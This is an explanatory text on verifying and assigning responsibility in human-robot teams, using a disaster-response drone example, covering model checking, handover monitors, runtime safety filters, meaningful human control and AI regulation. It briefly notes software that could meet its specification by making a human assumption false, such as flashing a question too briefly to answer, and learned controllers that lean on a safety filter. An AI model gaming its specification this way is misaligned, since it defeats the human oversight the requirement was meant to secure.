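The average number of attempts per waypoint is 1 divided by the average probability of success. The table gives this number for three of the skill settings that Feng and colleagues used, assuming that the workload can change between attempts.

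| Chance of a good picture (low / high workload) | Attempts when fresh | Attempts when tired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 / 0.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 / 0.1 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

The combined model of operator and drone has about 60,000 states. For a mission to three waypoints with the most skilled operator, on average the fastest strategy takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times. Avoiding the zones altogether takes at least 1,040 units. The program can plot all the best compromises between these extremes, so the operator can choose one before the flight.

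Strategies can also be tailored to individual operators. In another example, an operator who always avoids restricted zones gets a route that uses 8 units of fuel, while one who tends to fly through them gets a route that uses 5 units but crosses a zone.

Feng and colleagues found that the operator's choice of roads affected these compromises most, and that fatigue seemed to matter less than skill. The weaker effect of fatigue is partly due to their settings. Circling a waypoint takes 10 time units and flying one stretch of road takes 60, so fatigue adds only about 5 units per waypoint for the most skilled operator. Fatigue would matter more in a mission with short flights and long inspections.

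These results guarantee averages, not a probability of success. An average of 0.75 zone visits could mean one visit in 75% of missions or three visits in 25%. A team concerned about the risk of entering a zone at all should use the program to compute that probability instead.

The operator data are also fictional, although they follow general trends in research on human performance. The model accounts for operators taking worse pictures when tired, but not for them answering late or overlooking a casualty in a good picture. Unlike a yes-or-no check, it can reveal a rule that works but performs badly with a tired crew.

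### Planning for the worst operator

If a team does not know how its operators choose, it can treat the mission as a game and look for a strategy that works whatever the operator does. Feng and colleagues found that this can be too pessimistic, because an operator with complete freedom could send a drone in circles forever. They therefore assumed that the operator leaves each choice of road to the drone with a fixed probability, *p*.

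Suppose, as a simplified case, that the drone would take the direct road, but the operator always picks a detour of 120 time units that leads back to the same checkpoint. The average number of detours is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is one detour (120 units) if *p* is 0.5 and nine detours (1,080 units) if *p* is 0.1. If *p* is 0, the drone never gets past the checkpoint.

In the three-waypoint mission, the worst case with no delegation was about 3,500 time units. This is far longer than the 400 units for an operator with known habits, but this limit applies to every operator whose camera skills match the model.

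A team can also take a middle course by assuming that the operator's behaviour stays within a range. Suppose training records suggest that commanders choose a restricted road between 10% and 30% of the time. Over 20 choices, the worst case is an average of six restricted roads, compared with 20 if the model allows any behaviour. The guarantee no longer holds if a commander under stress goes outside the range.

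*Integrating Neurophysiological Sensors and Driver Models* (2019) treats a driver's stress as a move in a game in which the automated car must succeed with at least a set probability, whatever the human driver does. The car's sensors register stress about six seconds late, while a waiting car takes about two seconds to pull out. The controller therefore has to act about four seconds before the sensors can detect the driver's stress.

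### Calling the human early enough

Other controllers run autonomously and request human intervention only when they may be unable to meet their guarantees. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) sets four criteria for these controllers. The controller must determine from past and present information when it needs intervention, interrupt the person as little as possible, give at least *T* steps' notice, and operate correctly until the person is due to take over.

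The method starts by looking for a controller that needs no help. If none exists, the surroundings must have some way of forcing a failure, and the method uses this to build a warning system:

1. It maps the sequences of events that could force a failure.
2. It marks the states in which failure is imminent, or in which the surroundings can block a goal forever.
3. It finds a set of events that cuts off every path to those states, at least *T* steps in advance.
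4. It builds a monitor that alerts the person when one of those events occurs.

If there are many ways to cut off the paths, the method chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. An event has a higher penalty if it is far from danger, because the person would have to steer for longer, and a lower one if many other things could happen in the surroundings instead, because a failure is then less likely.

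In Li and colleagues' example, car A must keep car B in sight while car C approaches in the next lane. Car C could pull level with B and block A's view and path. With *T* = 1, the monitor alerts the driver if C advances two squares, or if C advances one square while B does not move.

Alerting a driver earlier causes more false alarms. Suppose the monitor alerts the driver at the first of *T* events that together lead to danger, and each later event has a 50% chance of happening. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If each event takes half a second, half the alerts precede real danger for a driver who reacts in 1 second (*T* = 2), but only 6% do for one who needs 2.5 seconds (*T* = 5). For a drone commander who needed 10 seconds, almost every alert would be false unless the software could predict events better.

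The method can catch a handover that would come too late, which a check of the control rule alone would miss if it ignored reaction time. But the guarantee ends *T* steps after the alert, even if the person has not responded, so a drone would need a fallback for that case, such as landing.

The guarantee also does not cover whether the person understands the situation. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers may rate takeover information more highly without being more aware of what is happening. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) tries to prepare drivers in advance with a controller that issues alerts to keep them attentive.

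Li and colleagues consider it unsafe for a controller to override the driver, because engineers can hardly model the surroundings completely. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) instead describes a controller that gives a hint when risk rises and forces the car to brake if the danger becomes serious. Forced braking covers the case where the driver ignores the hint, but it also means that a false alarm causes unwanted braking as well as a distraction.

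### When an assumption fails

Most of these guarantees have the form "if the assumptions hold, the system behaves correctly". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that such a guarantee permits any behaviour once an assumption fails. In the paper's example, an air traffic system works correctly as long as fewer than 100 aircraft arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving all of them without violating its specification.

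Assumptions about people often fail. If a drone's software is specified to behave correctly provided that the commander answers within 20 seconds, the specification allows any behaviour when the commander takes longer. The software could even satisfy the specification by making the assumption false, for example by showing its question too briefly for anyone to answer in time.

Bloem and colleagues therefore want a system not only to be correct, but also to keep its guarantees as far as possible when assumptions fail, keep trying when success is uncertain, and help the other side to meet the assumptions. They describe one method that tolerates up to *k* violations between periods of normal behaviour, provided those periods are long enough for the system to recover. With *k* = 2, a drone could continue safely after a commander missed two messages, but not necessarily after a third.

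### What a commander is able to know

Some errors come from missing information, and even a rested, careful operator could not avoid them. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use a logic of knowledge to find these cases. As defined in the previous section, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the agent.

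They apply this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then corrected it so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine used the old ones.

The operator would have seen the same screen if the machine had accepted the correction. Moses and Shamo prove that no operator, however well trained, could have detected the fault. They propose that the machine report that it is ready only after it has processed the new data. For the drone team, this would mean showing a commander's new route as active only once the drone had confirmed it.

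The standard definition unrealistically assumes that people work out every consequence of what they know. Moses and Shamo therefore add a limited form of knowledge consisting of what the display shows, what the person recognises at once, and what follows from these in one step of reasoning.

Suppose the screen shows a battery level of 20%. A commander might know that a drone returns to base at 20% and that a returning drone resists the joystick. Concluding that this drone will resist the joystick takes two steps, so the model does not count the conclusion as known. The team could train commanders on the direct rule, "at 20%, the joystick stops working", or display it on the screen.

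Moses and Shamo prove that if everything on the display and every rule the person relies on is true, then anything the person knows under the limited definition, they also know under the standard one. An engineer can therefore use the standard definition first, to find facts that nobody could know, and then the limited one, to find facts that people would have to work out. Neither definition predicts how often a commander will fail to look at the screen.

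### Interruptions on a Mars mission

A model with only a few states, such as "asking" and "steering", leaves out some of a team's habits and activities. In *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005) proposed verifying models written in Brahms, a language NASA uses to describe how people and machines work together. Each person or robot in a Brahms model has beliefs, and rules that start an activity when certain beliefs are present. Activities take time, and events can interrupt them. For example, a scientist waiting for data from a rover stops waiting when they notice that the rover is about to drill.

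In one of their scenarios, a Mars robot has orders to photograph two locations, and an astronaut interrupts it to ask for a picture of a third. Engineers would want to verify that:

- the robot interrupts its work as soon as the astronaut asks
- it photographs the right location
- it returns to its earlier tasks when told to
- pictures of all three locations are eventually available.

The last property can fail even if the robot obeys every order, because the astronaut may forget to tell it to resume. Checking who holds control would not reveal the missing pictures. The drone team faces the same risk when a bronze commander interrupts a search to inspect a roof. The team also has to decide what "resume" means if the planning agent has given the rest of the search to another drone in the meantime.

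Fisher and colleagues planned to translate Brahms models into a form that existing model checkers accept, but gave no verification results. They expected some models to be too complex to check and a team's activities to be difficult to describe accurately.

### Proof, simulation and trials together

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) used model checking, simulation and physical trials to check a robot that hands a person parts for a table. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is taking its weight. Model checking covers every case in a simplified model, physical trials cover a few cases in full detail, and simulation falls between the two.

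In the initial formal model, each sensor is right 95% of the time. The robot therefore recognises a ready person from a single set of readings with probability 0.95³, or 86%, which is below the 95% success rate that Webster and colleagues set for a factory. If the robot can take a second, independent set, the probability rises to 98%.

Repeated readings also make dangerous mistakes more likely. Suppose the person is pulling on the part but looking away. The chance that one set of readings wrongly indicates that they are ready is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 4.5%. Over ten independent sets, the chance of at least one such error rises to 37%. A probabilistic model can show this trade-off before anyone builds the robot.

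But the readings may not be independent. A sensor that misjudges the angle of someone's head will probably misjudge it again a tenth of a second later, so more readings would help less than the model predicts. Physical trials can reveal this dependence. The simulation runs the robot's real code, so it can expose programming errors that the formal model leaves out.

Webster and colleagues compared the results of the three methods and investigated any disagreements. The cause could be an inaccurate model, a badly worded requirement or a fault in one of the tools. They corrected the models and requirements until the methods agreed.

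The drone team could have found the weakness in its manual-control formulae this way. A simulation without the emergency condition would show commanders steering during emergencies, even though the formulae still held. This discrepancy would lead the engineer to the missing formula. The approach works only if someone has set up the simulator to check for that problem, because three methods based on the same misunderstanding will give matching results.

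The first formal model also assumes that the person is completely reliable, with zero probability of becoming bored or distracted. Webster and colleagues note that engineers could change these probabilities, for example to represent tiredness. The trials could provide data for estimating them, which would also address the lack of real data in Feng and colleagues' study.

### Which requirements can engineers formalise?

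All these methods need someone to state what the team requires. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 21 types, then tests those types on 448 more requirements from 19 other sources.

Requirements for failures and changes of control were rare in the second collection. Only four of the 448 requirements concerned overriding or shutting down a robot, three concerned starting or restarting it, and one concerned recovery from failure. None of the 61 requirements for emergency and first response fell into these three types or covered notifying people when a robot changes mode. Mavridou and colleagues consider this a real gap, although a few thorough requirements may be enough to cover a type well. Their taxonomy does not fully cover the need to anticipate a change of authority.

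They leave it to future work to determine which types engineers can formalise. The table lists five requirements from their collection, in shortened form, with an assessment of each.

| Requirement | Can an engineer write it as a formula? |
|---|---|
| Notify the operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode. | Yes. Every mode change must lead to a notification in the next step. |
| After a failure, resume only when someone outside the workspace restarts the robot. | Yes. No path may lead from failure to operation without that restart. |
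| Let the operator override the automation and take manual control. | Yes, once the team has agreed on any exceptions and a time limit. |
| Warn of a coming failure early enough for the user to adjust. | Partly. The team must first measure how long users need. |
| Give the operator enough information to intervene effectively. | Partly. A logic of knowledge can check what the display reveals, but only trials can show whether people use it well. |

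The third requirement conflicts with the drone team's rule, which blocks manual control while a drone is avoiding an intruder. A model checker would report a violation, and the team would have to decide whether to change the rule or write an exception into the requirement. Formalising a requirement can reveal conflicts over authority that are hard to see when it is written in ordinary language.

### Runtime filters for learned controllers

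Software that learns its behaviour is harder to verify in advance, but a second program can check each action before the machine carries it out. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe this arrangement for satellites in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*. A neural network trained by trial and error proposes a movement, and a filter checks it against 14 safety constraints on things such as power, temperature and distance from other objects. The filter lets safe movements through and modifies unsafe ones.

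A human supervisor can choose between networks trained for different purposes, set the filter's limits, and send commands that override the network. How well the filter protects the satellite therefore depends on how well the supervisor sets those limits. Hobbs and colleagues designed a prototype interface for the supervisor but left tests of its effectiveness to later work.

They also found that a network trained with a filter can come to depend on it, producing risky actions for the filter to correct. Penalising the network during training each time the filter intervened reduced this dependence. Dependence matters if the filter misses some unsafe actions, because the network may not have learned to behave safely without it.

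The drone team could put a similar filter between its planning agent and the drones. The filter would reject any route that needed more fuel than a drone had, crossed another drone's path or redirected a drone under manual control. It would examine only the proposed plan, so it would work the same way if the agent used a language model. But if the agent misunderstood an order and planned a safe route to the wrong school, the filter would accept the plan. The silver commander would still have to check that the plan served the purpose of the order.

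## Responsibility when authority is shared

In the false-alarm case described earlier, mud on a sensor led the drone's software to refuse the bronze commander's request to steer, although the commander could see that the sky was clear. Suppose that a casualty on a roof then dies before a ground crew arrives. Whether the commander is responsible depends on the kind of responsibility:

- Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a position. The bronze commander had a duty to search this part of the disaster area.
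- Causal responsibility is a person's actual contribution to an outcome. The commander's request had no effect on where the drone went.
- Moral responsibility makes it fair to praise or blame someone. It depends on what the person knew and whether they could act on it.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person has a duty but lacks the authority to control the processes that lead to the outcome. The bronze commander was in this position because they could ask for the flight controls but had no authority to overrule a refusal.

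The double bind applies only to the drone's flight. The commander could still have told the silver commander that the alarm was false and asked for a ground crew at once. A commander who did neither would share responsibility for the delay, but not for the refusal. Other people also contributed, including the engineers who gave commanders no way to challenge an alarm and whoever cleared the drone for take-off with a dirty sensor.

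A court would apply further conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of civil liability require only simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The commander met the knowledge condition but not the opportunity condition.

### Measuring a person's contribution

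More authority does not always mean more causal responsibility. A commander may be free to overrule the software but have no independent information to base a decision on. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model measures how much a person contributes by calculating how uncertain the outcome remains once we know everything the automation did:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the outcome, and *Y* is the automation's information, analysis and chosen action. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with a 50% chance has 1 bit. The result is 0 if the automation fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation.

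Suppose a commander decides 100 times whether to send a drone to a roof. The alarm is on in 20 of these cases, and the drone stays away whatever the commander wants. In the other 80, the commander sends it half the time, so it flies to a roof in 40 of the 100 cases.

- Without knowing about the alarm, the entropy is −0.4 log<sub>2</sub> 0.4 − 0.6 log<sub>2</sub> 0.6 = 0.97 bits.
- Once we know whether the alarm is on, the average entropy is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 bits.
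- The commander's share is 0.8 / 0.97, or about 82%.

This average doesn't show the double bind. The commander had no influence in any of the 20 alarm cases, including the one in which the casualty died. An investigator can't apply the formula to those cases alone, because the outcome is certain and the ratio becomes 0/0. Douer and Meyer designed the measure to compare systems in advance, and it suits that purpose better than assigning blame for one event.

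Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator can always overrule it, has some independent information, and knows how reliable the system is. The operator's share of responsibility depends mainly on whether the operator or the system is better at telling targets from non-targets. They measure this ability as the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets.

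| Ability to recognise targets | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| The system's is less than a third of the operator's | Almost 100% |
| Both are similarly poor | 60–80% |
| Both are similarly good | 40–60% |
| The system's is more than twice the operator's | Below 20% |
| The system's is more than three times the operator's | Close to 0% |

An operator with the final say may contribute almost nothing, because it is rational to follow a much better system. The operator's share rises if the operator and the system's designers weigh mistakes very differently. When the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, a large difference in how much evidence each requires raises that share from under 10% to 40–50%.

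These figures come from calculations that assume a perfectly rational operator. They also leave out time, so an operator who must approve each attack gets the same score as one who can only veto it. If a commander answers too late, that difference can determine whether the attack goes ahead.

A high score doesn't mean the person contributed anything useful. A commander who ignored the software and decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. One who checked every picture carefully and always agreed with the software would score 0%, even if they would have caught any mistake it made.

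### Who had the task and could have done it

Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, start from the tasks a team receives. They call a team weakly accountable for a failure if three conditions hold:

1. The task remains undone at the deadline.
2. The team had the task of completing it by then.
3. At some point after receiving the task, the team had a strategy that would have ensured its completion, whatever everyone else did.

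The team is fully accountable if no smaller team within it also meets these conditions. Yazdanpanah and colleagues write the third condition in alternating-time temporal logic, where ⟪Γ⟫*φ* means that team Γ has a strategy to make *φ* true. Existing model checkers can evaluate these formulas.

In one example, a vaccination project needs six units of vaccine, and three carriers can deliver five, three and two units. The first and third are given the delivery task, which they can complete together, but they don't deliver. They are accountable, but the two people who were going to inject the vaccine are not, because they would have received their task only after the delivery. If the organiser had instead given the whole project to all six workers at the start, the six together would be weakly accountable for the missing delivery and injections. The way a leader words an assignment can therefore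 change who is accountable for a failure.

By the same reasoning, the bronze commander is not responsible. Suppose the task was to photograph the roof by 10:15. An alarm could start at any time and block the joystick, so the commander had no strategy that guaranteed the photographs.

But the definition would also clear a commander who spent the whole time on a private phone call, because that commander had no guaranteed strategy either and the definition ignores whether they tried. The silver commander can avoid this problem by assigning a task that the bronze commander can guarantee, such as "Photograph the roof by 10:15, or tell me by 10:10 that you can't." As long as the radio works, a commander who reports the refusal has completed the task, and one who doesn't is accountable.

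The logic also treats people and software alike. If the commander and the planning agent could have completed a task only by working together, both belong to the accountable team. The agent cannot explain itself to an inquiry or compensate anyone, so the emergency service has to name a person who will answer for the agent's part.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, important decisions made with autonomous systems. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that policymakers and engineers adopted the principle without a detailed theory of what it means, and they propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

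The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. To explain it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image-recognition software that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The drone's alarm has a similar fault if it reacts to mud as it does to an aircraft.

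The reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers or other people involved, not only the operator, so a drone that refuses its commander may still be under meaningful human control. A rule against steering during an intruder alarm serves a good reason, the safety of other aircraft, but it fails the tracking condition if it keeps blocking the commander when there is no other aircraft. The condition therefore supports the earlier suggestion to let the commander challenge the alarm.

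How often the system must respond correctly depends on the context, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no general threshold. People can also disagree about whose reasons count. This disagreement especially matters for machines that switch between human and automatic control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use one example, dual-mode cars, to develop the tracking condition in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*.

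The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both parts. Suppose the drone's engineers know mud can cause false alarms but assume the commanders will deal with them. The commanders accept responsibility for the search but think the alarm is reliable. Nobody meets both parts, so there is a responsibility gap. The team could close it by having a named officer approve the control rule after seeing how often the alarm is wrong.

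Tracing can also lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a bronze commander who knew about the mud and asked for a launch anyway would be partly responsible for the later refusal. Van den Hoven argues that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. For the drone team, this means telling commanders before take-off exactly when the joystick will stop working.

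Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system's actions right. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack could meet them, and would be culpable because they were met.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, set a stricter requirement: people must make all the moral decisions, although machines may carry out decisions that people have already made. They call control that people exercise before a moral problem arises "prior control", which is close to the indirect control described earlier. It leaves more time to think than real-time control but can draw on less information about the situation.

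The drone's refusal rule is a form of prior control. Its designers had months to weigh the risk of a collision but could not have known that the sky over this roof would be clear. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible and allowing last-minute adjustments. Their recommendation also supports letting the commander challenge the alarm.

The line between carrying out a decision and making one is unclear. A torpedo aimed at a chosen ship carries out the decision of the crew that launched it, but an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has some freedom to interpret its orders. So does a drone that decides what counts as an intruder, though less is at stake.

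### Keeping a person in the loop to take the blame

Critics object that an organisation may keep a person in the loop mainly to have someone to blame. They call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has too little time to understand what is happening but is blamed for the design's failings.

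The rule requires a failing drone to get the silver commander's permission before crashing into the hangar, but the request could arrive two seconds before impact. The commander would then have the authority to decide without the time to find out who is in the hangar. The mission log would still record the crash as authorised.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that being in the loop is not enough to give a person control. They reply that tracing should do more than identify a culprit, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. This answers the objection only if an organisation checks those abilities, since otherwise it could accept a signed form as evidence that someone understands the system.

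Explanations could make the problem worse. Experiments in Verhagen's *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) suggest that people take on more moral responsibility when a software agent explains the possible consequences of a decision. This is useful when they can change the decision. But if the drone's software explains that refusing the joystick may cost a life and then refuses anyway, the commander may feel responsible for a death they could not prevent.

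Before a mission, the team could check whether each person will have enough time and information for every decision the rules assign to them, and whether a different answer would change what the machine does. If any of these conditions is not met, the team should change the rule or record the decision as belonging to the designers. This would also protect the mission, since Douer and Meyer expect people with little real influence to lose motivation or interfere more than necessary.

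### What current rules require

US Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this standard when it revised the directive in January 2023. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must stop the attack or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

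These provisions leave the commander responsible but don't settle how to divide responsibility between the commander and the people who built or approved the machine. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, warns that commanders who remain responsible will avoid even advanced machines if they don't trust them. It calls for clearer lines of responsibility and describes current safety-assurance methods as inadequate for human-robot teams.

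The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but it could apply to a civilian disaster team. The uses it classes as high-risk include dispatching emergency services and setting priorities for them, so a planning agent that decides which casualty a crew reaches first would probably be high-risk. Aviation law would mostly govern the drone's own flight software.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

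- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The drone team's planning agent can decline to replan, so the system would meet the provision on overriding only if the silver commander had another way to act, such as drawing the route by hand. The condition about a safe state also matters, because stopping the agent halfway through a revision could leave two drones on crossing routes.

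Article 26 addresses the double bind more directly. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An emergency service would not comply if it assigned oversight to someone who has no power to act on what they see.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as emergency dispatch.

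International rules for autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the regulations countries propose over the next two years could be legally binding or optional. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

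The negotiators can already draw on the final report of a group of government experts, which was adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. An earlier draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), would allow the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with international humanitarian law, and includes a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

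Countries disagree about what references to human judgement and control would require. In a statement in the United Nations record, Turkey said that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under that interpretation, a weapon could reject an operator's command during an attack without breaching the provision, as long as its use complied with existing law.

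The draft text also holds that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, a provision Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). The provision rules out blaming the weapon, but negotiators would still have to decide how to divide responsibility between the commander who ordered the attack, the operator whose command the weapon rejected and the people who designed it to do so.
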